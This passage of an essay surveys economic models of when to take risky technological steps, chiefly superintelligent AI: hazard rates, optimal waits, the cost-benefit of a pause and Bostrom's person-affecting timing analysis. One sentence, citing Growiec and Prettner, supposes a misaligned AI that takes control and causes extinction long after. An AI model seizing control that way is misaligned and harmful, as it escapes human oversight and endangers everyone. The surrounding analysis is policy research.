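ζ < 1 + β/(γ − 1)

With the simulation's values for β and γ, the limit is 5.

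This is less reassuring than it looks, because the limit remains 1 until the planner begins to make sacrifices, which in the simulation happens about 25 years after 2024. In reality people already give up something for safety, so the simulation is probably too stark, but it isn't obvious that the higher limit applies yet. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also admit that the model exaggerates the savings from shared precautions, because each laboratory needs some equipment of its own. They conclude only that speed has an ambiguous effect on transition risk, and that good policy can make speed safer.

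In a later version, dated December 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner look for the growth rate that minimizes the risk and find that it is typically positive and may easily be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter article, quotes a passage from this version about experiments that become disproportionately dangerous as they speed up. In that case, the safest growth rate may be finite, but any state risk keeps it above zero.

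A small example shows how the two kinds of risk pull against each other. Suppose a stage of development takes 100 years at ordinary speed, with a constant state hazard of 0.1% a year, and that the yearly transition hazard increases with the square of the speed. The probabilities of getting through the stage are:

| Transition hazard at ordinary speed | Half speed | Ordinary speed | Double speed |
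|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025% a year | 80.9% | 88.2% | 90.5% |
| 0.1% a year | 77.9% | 81.9% | 77.9% |
| 0.4% a year | 67.0% | 60.7% | 42.7% |

In each row, the safest of the three speeds is also the safest of all possible speeds. Making experiments four times as dangerous halves the safest speed. 2PM claims that slower progress is safer only under "extremely narrow conditions", but that doesn't follow from the passage it quotes, because a safest speed above zero may still be well below the present one.

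### When safety does not keep pace with technology

Speeding up can also destroy a civilization that would otherwise have had a chance of surviving. In an example from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, the hazard is A multiplied by x, but x is no longer chosen and falls as 1/(1 + t)² regardless of technology. This might happen if the policies and institutions that protect people improved only with time. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, the total hazard is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the total hazard is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

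It matters a great deal whether protection improves with technology and wealth or with the passage of time. Vaccines and disease monitoring seem to improve with technology. But trust between rival governments and experience of running a new institution may take years to build, even in rich countries.

Safety could also depend on research that people choose to do before they go further. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models an AI laboratory that can divide its computing power between safety research, more capable systems and customers. Only slowing down adds months of state risk and leaves the risk of each advance unchanged, much as Trammell and Aschenbrenner would expect. But if the laboratory first works only on safety, then develops its systems at the original pace while putting spare computing power into more safety research, the probability of catastrophe in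 Gan's main scenario is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. This result depends on safety research reaching a minimum level of productivity, which nobody has measured. The scenario's figures come from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

People can rarely speed up every technology equally, and they may not want to. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that if AI capable of transforming society could arrive soon, several years of differential technological development could be quite valuable. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result concerns speeding up all technologies equally, so it gives little guidance on whether to speed up any particular one.

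The planner is perhaps the least realistic part of the argument. *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* quotes Carl Shulman's objection to an early draft that countries may spend money on war and dangerous technology because they fear being conquered, no matter how rich they become. If so, greater wealth won't necessarily bring greater safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an argument by Shulman and Elliott Thornley that present policy is far from the best even for people who discount the future at ordinary rates. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that slowing technology would reduce the total risk only if policy failures were severe and lasting enough to outweigh the safety that wealth would otherwise bring.

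The model can't establish whether it is that severe, because that depends on governments. In the worst case, governments never respond and the hazard keeps rising with technology. Catastrophe is then certain at any rate of progress, but it comes sooner if progress is faster.

### Whether progress brings the end closer

If humanity ends sooner, that is a loss even if it was bound to end eventually. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's results mostly concern whether a catastrophe ever happens, but Ord also counts the years that people would lose. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, he asks whether bringing all progress forward by one year would be good, given that humanity must end some day.

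Suppose the quality of life in five successive years would be 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, a total of 15, after which humanity ends. If something outside human control sets the date of the end, such as the sun burning out, advancing progress by a year changes the sequence to 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and the total rises to 20. But if progress itself causes the end, for instance through the discovery of an easily made weapon that no one could survive, the end also comes a year earlier. That leaves only 2, 3, 4 and 5, a total of 14. Ord compares this to skipping an early song on an album that gets better as it goes on, since the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song.

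Ord argues that evidence of past improvements can't settle whether faster progress would be good, because the answer depends on what will eventually end humanity. He doesn't claim that progress is bad. Even a small chance that humanity's end will have an external cause might justify faster progress. He calculates that a 10% chance would be enough if the final years would be ten times as good as the present ones.

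Ord's example of the fatal discovery is consistent with Trammell and Aschenbrenner's results because it involves transition risk. If humanity finds the weapon a year sooner, the probability of catastrophe is still 100%, and humanity loses a year. With state risk, advancing progress by a year moves the whole hazard curve forward, so civilization avoids a year of danger. Ord also notes this possibility, and calls Trammell and Aschenbrenner's way of covering the range between the two kinds of risk promising. They find that faster growth can shorten civilization's expected lifetime when γ is below 1, since it may move people sooner from fairly safe conditions to permanently dangerous ones.

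If advancing all progress turned out to be harmful, Ord would want to advance only some kinds. He points out that if advancing everything is bad but advancing some kinds is good, advancing the rest must be even worse than advancing everything. This might favour advancing moral and institutional progress, and perhaps even delaying science, technology and economic growth.

### Deferring a decision and halting technology

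Ord says his argument does not directly undermine the view that progress is better than stasis. But rejecting permanent stasis leaves most practical questions open. *Safe Stasis Fallacy*, an online essay, describes the choice as one between different risks, and accepts that people who see the danger of stagnation may still disagree about whether to accelerate, favour protective technologies or stop.

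Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation makes it fairly easy to estimate how much a temporary halt to all technology would lower the chance of survival. If technology stopped for ten years at today's annual hazard of 0.1% and then resumed its old path, the chance of survival would fall from 65% to 64.4%. A halt of 100 years would reduce it to 58.8%, and one of 1,000 years to 23.9%. The ten-year halt would slightly improve the chance of survival overall if people used the time to reduce the risk of one later step from 10% to 9%. A thousand-year halt would lower it even if people removed that risk completely.

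Postponing a single technology should usually do less harm, and may be part of the policy that makes civilization safer. In the model with a planner, banning a dangerous production process is one way to lower x, and richer societies choose stricter measures. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their paper is not an argument against regulating risky technologies, and that one benefit of growth is that it brings severe regulation sooner. A government could accept their whole argument and still ban a particular experiment for fifty years.

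The important exception is a decision that would itself reduce the hazard. A world that waited a century to settle other planets, while improving its vaccines and detecting new diseases earlier, would probably lose little. If it spent the same century failing to agree on controls for engineered pathogens, it would face much of the danger from them throughout that time, even as its other technology improved.

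## The case for waiting until a dangerous step is safer

Some steps that could lower the hazard, such as launching a superintelligent AI, are themselves dangerous. If most existential risk lies in a few such steps, the years before each one are fairly safe, and people can use them to prepare. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) takes this view and considers halting the most advanced AI development for decades. It argues that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify such measures. It adds that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

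### The best moment to act

A simple model shows how long the wait should be. Suppose that people face a constant background hazard of r a year and can take a dangerous step whenever they like. The step causes a catastrophe with probability x. If it succeeds, it ends all further risk. Preparation makes x fall at a rate of k a year, so that after T years it is x(T) = x₀ exp(−kT), where x₀ is its value today. The probability of long-run survival is then

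S(T) = exp(−rT) × (1 − x(T))

The first factor is the chance of surviving the wait, and the second is the chance that the step succeeds. A little more waiting shrinks the first factor at the rate r. It also raises the chance of success, 1 − x, by kx a year, a proportional gain of kx/(1 − x). Waiting is worthwhile as long as this gain is larger than r, and the best moment to act comes when the two are equal:

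x = r / (r + k)

Suppose the background hazard is 0.1% a year, the step would carry a 20% risk today, and preparation reduces this risk at a rate of 10% a year. Acting at once gives an 80% chance of survival. Under the rule, one waits until the risk is about 1%, which takes 30 years and gives a 96% chance of survival. Waiting more than about 223 years would be worse than acting at once, because the background hazard alone would by then have brought the chance of survival below 80%.

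The answer changes a good deal with the hazard and the speed of preparation. Each row below starts from a 20% risk:

| Background hazard (r) | Rate of preparation (k) | Risk at which to act | Best wait | Chance of survival | Wait that is no better than acting at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10% | 0.1% | 53 years | 99.4% | 2,231 years |
| 0.1% | 10% | 1.0% | 30 years | 96.1% | 223 years |
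| 0.1% | 2% | 4.8% | 72 years | 88.6% | 221 years |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9.1% | 79 years | 84.0% | 194 years |
| 1% | 10% | 9.1% | 8 years | 84.0% | 19 years |
| 1% | 2% | 20% | none | 80.0% | none |

A higher background hazard shortens the wait. Slower preparation raises the level of risk that people should eventually accept, but it can also lengthen the wait, because even this easier target takes longer to reach. In the last row, the target would be 33%, and the step is already safer than that, so waiting isn't worthwhile. With preparation at 10% a year, waiting is worthwhile from the start unless the background hazard is above 2.5% a year.

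Waiting somewhat too long is a smaller mistake than acting too soon. In the 30-year example, acting 20 years early lowers the chance of survival from 96.1% to 91.7%, while acting 20 years late lowers it only to 95.0%. This matters because nobody is likely to know the step's risk precisely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* points out that the field of AI has no reliable way to predict when a system will become dangerous, and therefore recommends conservative limits.

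The model doesn't support waiting forever, because under a constant hazard even a very dangerous step is eventually better than never acting. The rule can mislead if preparation progresses unevenly. When research has stalled but a breakthrough is coming, the gain from one more year may be below r, even though waiting ten years would be well worth it.

### Actors with more to fear than humanity has

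Whoever takes the step may care more about their own survival than about humanity's. Suppose a government believes it has a 1% chance each year of being destroyed by a nuclear war, while the annual risk to humanity is 0.1%. Based on the risk to itself, the government should act after 8 years, when the step still carries a 9.1% risk. Humanity's chance of survival would then be 90%, compared with 96% if the government had waited 30 years.

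In such a world, progress in safety can increase the risk to humanity. Suppose the step has a 12% risk today and researchers expect to reduce this to 2% in ten years. The government would wait, because waiting gives it an 88.7% chance of survival and acting now gives it 88%. Then someone publishes a partial remedy that lowers today's risk to 8%. Acting now gives the government a 92% chance, so it goes ahead. Humanity would have had a 97% chance of survival if the government had waited, so the remedy has lowered humanity's chance by five percentage points.

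Rivalry gives governments another reason to hurry. Economists usually expect investors to delay an irreversible investment when its results are extremely uncertain. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan asks why the United States and China are instead accelerating their spending on AI while acknowledging that it could cause a global catastrophe. Tan models their race as a game in which each side wants to move first. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) considers how much two such rivals would compromise on safety, depending on which has more technical knowledge, how much performance they must give up to be safe, and how hostile they are to each other. The best date for humanity to take a dangerous step may therefore be one that no government would choose.

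### What a year's delay does to the risk from AI

McAleese applied this kind of comparison to superintelligent AI in August 2022. He guessed that a system launched that year would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. He also guessed that each year of research on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue human aims, would reduce this risk by about one percentage point. Early progress might be easier than later progress, but he expected more researchers to join the field and their work to become more relevant as they learned what kind of system they would have to align. He therefore assumed that progress would be constant and that the problem would take about 50 years to solve.

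Using the estimates in *The Precipice*, McAleese put the total state risk from natural disasters, nuclear war and environmental damage at about 0.003% a year, about 1/300 of the yearly gain from alignment research. If these were the only dangers, the world could put off superintelligence for 1,000 years with a total existential risk of about 3%.

Other dangerous technologies make a long delay less attractive. Ord estimates the existential risk this century at 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 from unforeseen human-made dangers and 1 in 50 from other human-made ones, or about 8% in total. A well-aligned AI might help people through all of these, so launching it first would leave them with one dangerous step instead of several. McAleese concluded that hurrying might reduce the total risk if these other dangers were greater than the danger from AI, or were growing.

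But the best launch date depends on how much each risk changes with another year of waiting, so the total risks can be misleading. Spread evenly over a century, the 8% is less than 0.1% a year. One percentage point of progress on alignment would raise the chance of a successful launch from 50% to 51%, a relative gain of 2%. Even if the whole 8% were concentrated in the next ten years, it would be about 0.9% a year, and waiting would still be better. On McAleese's figures, a 50-year wait would raise the chance of survival from 50% to about 95%.

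He says those figures are guesses, and the expected launch date has moved earlier since he made them. He cited a forecast from the website Metaculus that gave artificial general intelligence an even chance of arriving by 2041. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, cite a median Metaculus forecast from April 2026 of 2032 for AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. The two forecasts may not describe quite the same thing. But if the risk fell by one percentage point a year from 50% in 2022, a launch in 2032 would carry a 40% risk, compared with 31% in 2041.

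### When the benefits justify the danger

So far the only aim has been survival, but people also want the benefits of a dangerous technology. Charles Jones's *Life and Growth* (2013; published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2016) studies how much danger those benefits could justify. It compares research to Russian roulette because most new ideas make people richer, but an occasional one kills people.

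In his simplest version, each generation lives for one period and decides whether to do research. With probability 1 − π the research raises consumption by a fraction g, and with probability π it kills the whole generation. Research is worthwhile, to a close approximation, if

g > v × π / (1 − π)

where v is the value of a period of life, measured in periods of consumption. If g is 2% and v is 6, people should accept a risk of up to about 0.33%.

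Whether they keep accepting the risk as they grow richer depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is below 1, v eventually levels off, and research that was once worth the risk remains worth it. If γ is 1 or more, v keeps rising and the acceptable risk keeps falling, until a society that at first accepted the gamble decides it is rich enough and stops. When γ is 2, for example, v doubles from 6 to 12 once consumption has grown by 86%, and the acceptable risk falls to 0.17%.

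This is an argument for stopping rather than waiting, because nothing people do in the model makes the next idea safer. Jones also built a richer version in which scientists can work on life-saving ideas. If γ is high enough, the best policy in that version moves scientists and workers towards safety. Consumption never stops growing, but it might grow by 1% a year when 4% was possible.

Jones later turned to AI in *The A.I. Dilemma*, published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024. In the working-paper version (Jones 2023), he supposes that advanced AI raises economic growth to 10% a year and carries a 1% risk of extinction for each year of use. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or six times average consumption. Under these assumptions, people should keep using the AI until they are so rich that a year of life is worth ten times their consumption, because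 ten is the ratio of the growth rate to the annual risk. If γ is 1, that takes 40 years, multiplies consumption by 55 and carries a total extinction risk of 33%. If γ is 2, it takes four and a half years and the total risk is 4%. If the annual risk is 2%, they should not use the AI at all for either value of γ.

He then considered a single gamble. Society either adopts AI, accepting an immediate one-off risk of extinction, or does without it forever. The highest risk worth taking is:

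| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the mortality | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because wealth can improve anyone's life only so much. Longer lives justify a much larger risk. Halving mortality would double life expectancy from 100 years to 200, and unlike extra wealth, extra years of life don't lose their value in these models.

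Giving more weight to future generations makes the results diverge further. The acceptable risk falls towards zero without the medical benefits, since more is at stake, but can exceed 90% with them, because all those future people would also live longer. The higher figure depends on treating a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, which would lower the acceptable risk.

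These limits show whether a gamble is better than never adopting AI, but a gamble that passes this test today may be a better one in ten years. Jones notes in his conclusion that it may be best to delay until the risk can fall no further. For a rough estimate of how much waiting matters, suppose the risk starts at the 29% limit, preparation reduces it by 10% a year, and the future is discounted at 2% a year, as Jones in effect does. If the benefits of AI relative to life without it stay the same, the best time to adopt it is when the risk has fallen to about 5%, so adopting it at 29% would mean accepting nearly six times as much risk.

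An online extension of Jones's work, *'The AI Dilemma'*, tests a six-month pause. It assumes that AI produces 30% growth and that the pause reduces the yearly danger of using it from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause is worthwhile only if extra consumption keeps much of its value as people grow richer, and then only with a low discount rate or the larger reduction in risk. In the other cases, people use the AI so briefly that making it slightly safer probably does too little to make up for the lost growth. A correction in August 2025 reported an error in the post's estimate of the best pause length, and the corrected version finds that some pause is best in certain cases.

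Growiec and Prettner are more cautious about cases in which people can't eliminate the risk of extinction. A planner acting for humanity may then prefer not to develop such AI at all, unless there is no limit to how much wealth can improve a life. Bostrom (2026), who considers only people alive today, compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease rather than to Russian roulette.

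### What a pause in science would gain

Pausing all research would postpone its benefits along with its dangers. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) estimates how large the dangers would have to be to justify a pause. In the paper's main model, scientific progress will make deadly viruses much easier to engineer in 15 years. A one-year pause delays this dangerous period by a year but leaves later generations poorer and less healthy than they would have been.

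The gain equals the loss if the dangerous period raises everyone's yearly chance of dying by about 0.15 percentage points, or 0.13 with a more realistic treatment of health. Either rate would be terrible, equivalent to a pandemic that killed 1% of humanity about every seven years.

Clancy compares this with a forecasting tournament for 170 people. About half were specialists and half were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The specialists' answers imply an extra 0.0385 percentage points a year, and the superforecasters' only 0.0021. Both are well below the break-even rate, so by these forecasts a pause would do more harm than good if the worst outcome were a series of terrible pandemics.

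The possibility of extinction changes the case. The specialists' forecasts imply a yearly risk of extinction, or of an equally final collapse, of about 1 in 4,400, while the superforecasters' imply about 1 in 625,000. Clancy measures the value of the long-run future in years of the whole world's present welfare. He finds that a pause is justified under the specialists' forecasts if the future is worth at least 95 to 472 such years, depending on the model of health. Under the superforecasters' forecasts, the threshold is about 19,000 to 91,000 years. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, but anyone who expects a good future lasting millions of years would favour the pause on either set of forecasts.

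That conclusion assumes that the pause postpones the danger. If the necessary knowledge is already in print, and progress in AI will soon make it usable, pausing science loses the benefits without preventing any harm. Clancy's pause also does less than the wait in the earlier model, because it only delays the danger. If people spent the year improving vaccines and laboratory controls, the pause would be justified at a lower rate of danger, though a pause in all science would also stop much of that work.

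### If preparation stalls or the danger grows

Waiting is worthwhile only if it makes the step safer, and even successful research brings diminishing returns. If an AI laboratory's safety knowledge grows by 5% a month, a 12-month pause counts as about 9 effective months under Gan's formula, and a 24-month pause as only 14.

At a background hazard of 0.1%, though, waiting can be worthwhile even if preparation is likely to fail. Waiting 30 years lowers the chance of survival from 80% to 77.6% if the risk of the step stays at 20%, but raises it to 96.1% if preparation goes as planned. The wait is therefore worthwhile if the plan has at least a 13% chance of working. At a hazard of 1%, where the best wait is 8 years, the plan needs a 60% chance of working. If no amount of work could bring the risk of the step below 5%, the best wait at the lower hazard would only shorten from 30 years to 28,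 and the chance of survival would be 91%.

Preparation may not be able to continue at its old pace when everything else stops. McAleese expected alignment research to become more useful as researchers learned the techniques behind the first superintelligent system. A halt to AI development might leave them studying systems quite unlike the one they would eventually have to make safe.

A background hazard that grows during the wait is a more serious problem. Suppose it starts at 0.1% a year and increases by 5% a year. The best wait falls from 30 years to 20, which is tolerable, but the longest wait that is no worse than acting at once falls from 223 years to 50.

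There are reasons to expect such growth during a pause in AI. Computers would continue to improve unless governments stopped that too, and cheaper hardware would bring in groups that, as McAleese points out, might be unable to afford a safety team. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* warns that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous on present trends. It therefore defends restrictions on research, while accepting that these are normally a bad idea. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause between two rivals in which the follower initially needs 12 months to catch up with the leader. After both have kept to the agreement for 24 months, the follower needs less than 6. A pause that was safe at first could therefore become harder to maintain every year, even if nobody broke the rules.

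The model also assumes that a successful step ends the background hazard. If it only reduces the hazard, from r to some lower level s, people should wait longer, because delay costs them only the difference. The rule becomes

x = (r − s) / (r − s + k)

In the example, a step that halved the hazard would be worth taking after 37 years, when its risk had fallen to 0.5%, instead of after 30.

A step may also seem to have succeeded when it hasn't. Growiec and Prettner describe cases in which a misaligned AI causes extinction long after taking control, perhaps because it has gained a new ability. If the step would leave the hazard higher than before (s > r), as the first nuclear weapons probably did, no amount of preparation makes it worth taking for the sake of survival.

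## The case for only a short wait, judged by people alive today

Waiting is far more dangerous for individuals than for humanity as a whole, if humanity has only a small chance of perishing each year. About 170,000 people die every day, and anyone who dies before a life-saving technology arrives gets nothing from it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers how long people should wait for superintelligent AI if only the interests of those already alive count. In most of his cases, the answer is less than ten years, and often much less.

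Bostrom calls this standard person-affecting, and contrasts it with an impersonal one that also counts everyone who might be born later. By the person-affecting standard, ordinary death is the main risk that builds up during a delay, even though one person's death is not an existential catastrophe, because civilization goes on. This emphasis differs markedly from that of *Astronomical Waste*, which put safety far ahead of speed. The newer paper was still at version 1.0 in August 2026, and he plans to revise it.

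### Risky surgery for a fatal condition

Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. The patient is unlikely to die on any given day, but the danger accumulates. Surgery might kill the patient at once or add many healthy years. Waiting for a better surgeon could be sensible, but the patient may die first. Bostrom prefers this comparison to Russian roulette because someone who declines to play roulette is safe, whereas everyone now alive will die fairly soon unless medicine improves enormously.

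His simplest model offers a choice between launching now and never launching. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, he assumes that new medicine holds everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

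(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%.

When a reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* took 97% to be an acceptable risk, Bostrom replied in the online discussion that the figure shows only where life expectancy stops rising, and that the model leaves out many things that matter. The figure also depends heavily on the assumptions. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%. If people discount future years at 3% a year, his equations imply a limit of about 44% even with the full 1,400 years, because most of those years are too distant to count for much.

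### Waiting for a safer launch

The second model lets people choose the date, while safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year. Until the launch, people die at a rate m₀ of 2.5% a year, or 1 in 40. Afterwards the rate is m₁, about 0.07%. If discounting is the only refinement, life expectancy is highest when people launch at a risk of

x = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + ρ + k)

where ρ is the discount rate and k is the rate at which research reduces the risk. Without discounting, and with the risk falling by 10% a year, x is about 19%.

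Bostrom then adds discounting, a better quality of life after success, and aversion to risk. The table shows his recommended delays when the risk falls by 10% a year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Risk at launch, if people wait | Delay if risk today is 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only years of life count | 19% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
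| Future years discounted at 3% | 15% | none | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life twice as good after success | 25% | none | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Aversion to risk | 18–21% | none | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting lengthens the wait because it reduces the value of a very long life more than the value of the years people could lose soon. A better life after success shortens the wait, but only up to a point, because people have to survive the launch to enjoy it. On these figures, the risk worth taking never rises above about 34%, however good that life is. A better life can also reverse the effect of discounting, since impatient people want the improvement sooner. With a 50% risk today and life twice as good afterwards, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 3% shortens the wait from 7.7 years to 6.7.

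Most people value ten extra years more in a short life than in a very long one, which makes them averse to risking the years they have left. Few would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. Bostrom took the strength of this aversion from research in health economics. That research concerns lives of ordinary length, so it may be a poor guide to how people would value years of life beyond age 1,200.

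Both very slow and very fast safety research favor little or no waiting. With a 50% risk today and no other refinements to the model, people should launch at once if research reduces the risk by only 1% a year, because too many of them would die waiting for a small improvement. At 10% a year they should wait 9.4 years, and at 90% a year only 1.7, because the work is soon done. In this model, long waits make sense only when the risk is very high and progress is neither very fast nor negligible.

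### Moving fast and then pausing

Bostrom expects a burst of progress in safety research once the first superintelligent system exists, followed by diminishing returns. Until then, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once they have the real system, they can test it under controlled conditions and perhaps use its abilities to help with the research.

In one of his scenarios, the system becomes available after five years, during which the risk falls by 5% a year. The risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next twelve months, 5% a year for five more years, and 2% a year after that. The best pause after the system becomes available is about nine months if the risk today is 20%, 1.3 years if it is 50%, and five years if it is 95%. These results account for the discounting, the better life and the aversion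 to risk.

The 1.3-year pause ends exactly when the second period of rapid progress does, and many of Bostrom's other results also fall at the end of one of these periods. Nobody has measured how long the periods would last, so the advice to pause for about a year mostly reflects an assumption about when research would slow down. Even after the pause, the risk at launch would still be about 20% if it is 50% today.

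If people can also shorten the five years of development, in the model it is usually better to do so. With a 50% risk today, the best plan is to skip those years and then pause for 1.3 years. The risk at launch would be about 26%, but people would reach the long life that success might bring five years sooner. Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This advice assumes that a system built very quickly would be as easy to study and make safe as one built slowly.

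He also considers tests that reveal how dangerous the system is. People would then need a policy that responds to the results rather than a fixed date. Suppose they begin with no idea whether the risk is 1%, 99% or one of five levels in between. In the same scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and reduces the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In some other scenarios it shortens the pause, because good results allow an earlier launch. The tests in the model are too crude to reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. They also help only if whoever controls the launch is willing to act on the results.

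The best length of pause also depends on the death rate before launch. If other medical advances cut mortality to the level Bostrom expects from superintelligence, the best pause in this scenario would lengthen from 1.3 to 6.3 years when the risk today is 50%. With a lower discount rate and a higher initial risk, it could last for decades. He thinks mortality is more likely to rise than fall around the time superintelligence arrives, since near-superintelligent AI might help people make biological weapons or provoke a major war. Doubling the death rate shortens some pauses, though usually not by much.

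### How a pause can go wrong

These calculations assume that someone can choose the date and keep to it. Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. A pause that comes too early may seem pointless and make people less willing to accept another when it would help. Badly designed rules might add paperwork without improving safety. Development could move to secret projects or less cooperative countries, and an exemption for national security could shift it into the military. Rival governments might cheat, or accuse each other of cheating.

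Calls for a pause may also backfire if nobody acts on them. If no catastrophe follows, people may stop listening to those who warned of one. A campaign could draw governments' attention to the military value of AI and intensify the race, lead some activists to violence, or provoke the industry into uniting against safety researchers. A successful pause could cause a recession and make politics more bitter. It would also prolong people's exposure to existing AI and to other dangers that a more advanced system might have reduced. Meanwhile, algorithms could improve and a hardware overhang could develop.

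Two of the dangers could lead to lock-in. Enforcing a pause might require a powerful control apparatus, which could push the world towards totalitarianism. A temporary ban could also become permanent, formally or through repeated extensions. Bostrom suggests that the people in charge might always be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, and that their successors might feel the same. In the basic model of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the launch comes on the planned date, because the risk worth taking stays the same while research keeps lowering the actual risk. One reader thought the models would lead to endless postponement because each new generation would calculate a fresh delay, but that would need some further cause, such as stalled research or leaders who keep changing the standard.

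Bostrom gives no probabilities for these failures, and some of them could follow from almost any controversial safety policy. Another reader objected that several are failures to achieve a pause, since a proper pause would also cover algorithms and secret projects. The objection is fair, but a government deciding whether to attempt a pause has to allow for the possibility that it will get a bad one.

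The danger also depends on who pauses. Bostrom most favours a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, because the pause ends naturally when a competitor catches up. However, he thinks the present lead is only a few months. A government moratorium could last longer, but it carries a greater risk of militarization and of outlasting its purpose. A tightly enforced international ban would prevent development from moving elsewhere, so it could be the hardest to end. He sees more promise in short agreements, for instance between the United States and China, to suspend large training runs while inspectors check that the main computing centres are idle.

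### Why the moral standard changes the answer

The preference for a short wait depends mainly on whose losses count. Under the earlier rule for survival, which resembles one that Binder proposed in 2021, people facing an extinction hazard of 0.1% a year should act when the risk has fallen to about 1%, if safety improves by 10% a year. With the same technology and safety research, replacing the extinction hazard with a death rate of 2.5% a year raises that threshold to 20%.

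With a 20% risk today, the best wait for humanity's survival is the 30 years found earlier, which gives a 96% chance of survival. If only years of life count, the best wait for people alive today is eight months, which lowers humanity's chance to about 81%. But waiting 30 years would reduce the life expectancy of people alive today from about 1,120 years to about 680, because more than half of them would die before the launch.

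In a comment on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader recalculated the delays for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. In this example, the wait grows from eight months to 11 years. The risk at launch falls from about 19% to 6%, which raises humanity's chance of survival to about 93%. Existing people would keep nine tenths of what they hoped to gain, and humanity would get most of the benefit of the 30-year wait. Someone who gives future generations even modest weight should probably reject the shortest delays.

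The best time to launch also differs among people alive today. By Bostrom's formula without discounting, someone with 10 years left to live should accept a risk of about 48%, but someone with 60 years left only about 13%. If the risk today is 50%, the first person should wait four months and the second nearly 13 years. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch, since the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait. It would favour a later launch if life added little value after about 70, but he doubts that the extra years would add so little if people were healthy. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

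### What the calculation leaves out

People want more than long and pleasant lives for themselves. Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, objected in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that they may also want their children to be happy, want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours a later launch, but concern for ageing parents an earlier one. He added that AI might make the world easier to understand. He accepted that people may want the world not to end, but said this belonged in an analysis of existential risk, which he had left for later.

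Even with that reply, the person-affecting case is incomplete. If people alive today want humanity to continue, its extinction would frustrate their wishes as well as prevent future lives. It is uncertain how strongly they want this. One participant argued that politicians would be horrified by a world in which everyone became infertile but lived happily to the end. Another cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people, when asked in the simplest way, did not regard human extinction as uniquely bad. Bostrom argued that governments usually give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now, but someone can care little about that distant future and still want there to be a next generation.

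The mathematician Olle Häggström makes a related objection in *Full speed ahead!*. He thinks most people would refuse even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000, though he offers no survey to support this. He also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, and would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone took such a gamble. Bostrom answered a similar point from Kulveit by saying that a patient makes the final decision about surgery but still benefits from an analysis of the odds. This explains why the analysis could be useful to voters, but it doesn't give a developer permission to take the risk on everyone else's behalf.

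The model also assumes that everyone receives the new medicine. If only about 3,000 billionaires received it, as one reader supposed, average life expectancy would rise by less than five hours, and the limit in the simplest model would fall from 97% to about 0.001%. If a tenth of the world's population received it, the limit would still be 77%, but the other nine tenths would bear the risk and gain nothing. Bostrom accepts that some countries and investors might benefit more than others, but treats those questions as outside the paper's scope.

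Häggström regards the person-affecting standard's restriction to existing people as a deniability clause that would let Bostrom disown reckless advice as merely the result of a calculation. Bostrom says in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the analysis by itself doesn't support any particular policy. In the discussion of the paper, he said he would not argue that the person-affecting standard is correct, only that it may be one part of a more complicated moral view. He had also planned to analyse the best timing for reducing existential risk, but left that for future work "which might never get done". He wrote that if people could become safe both individually and collectively, the person-affecting standard would favour developing AI much more slowly.

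## The case that risk will never fall far enough

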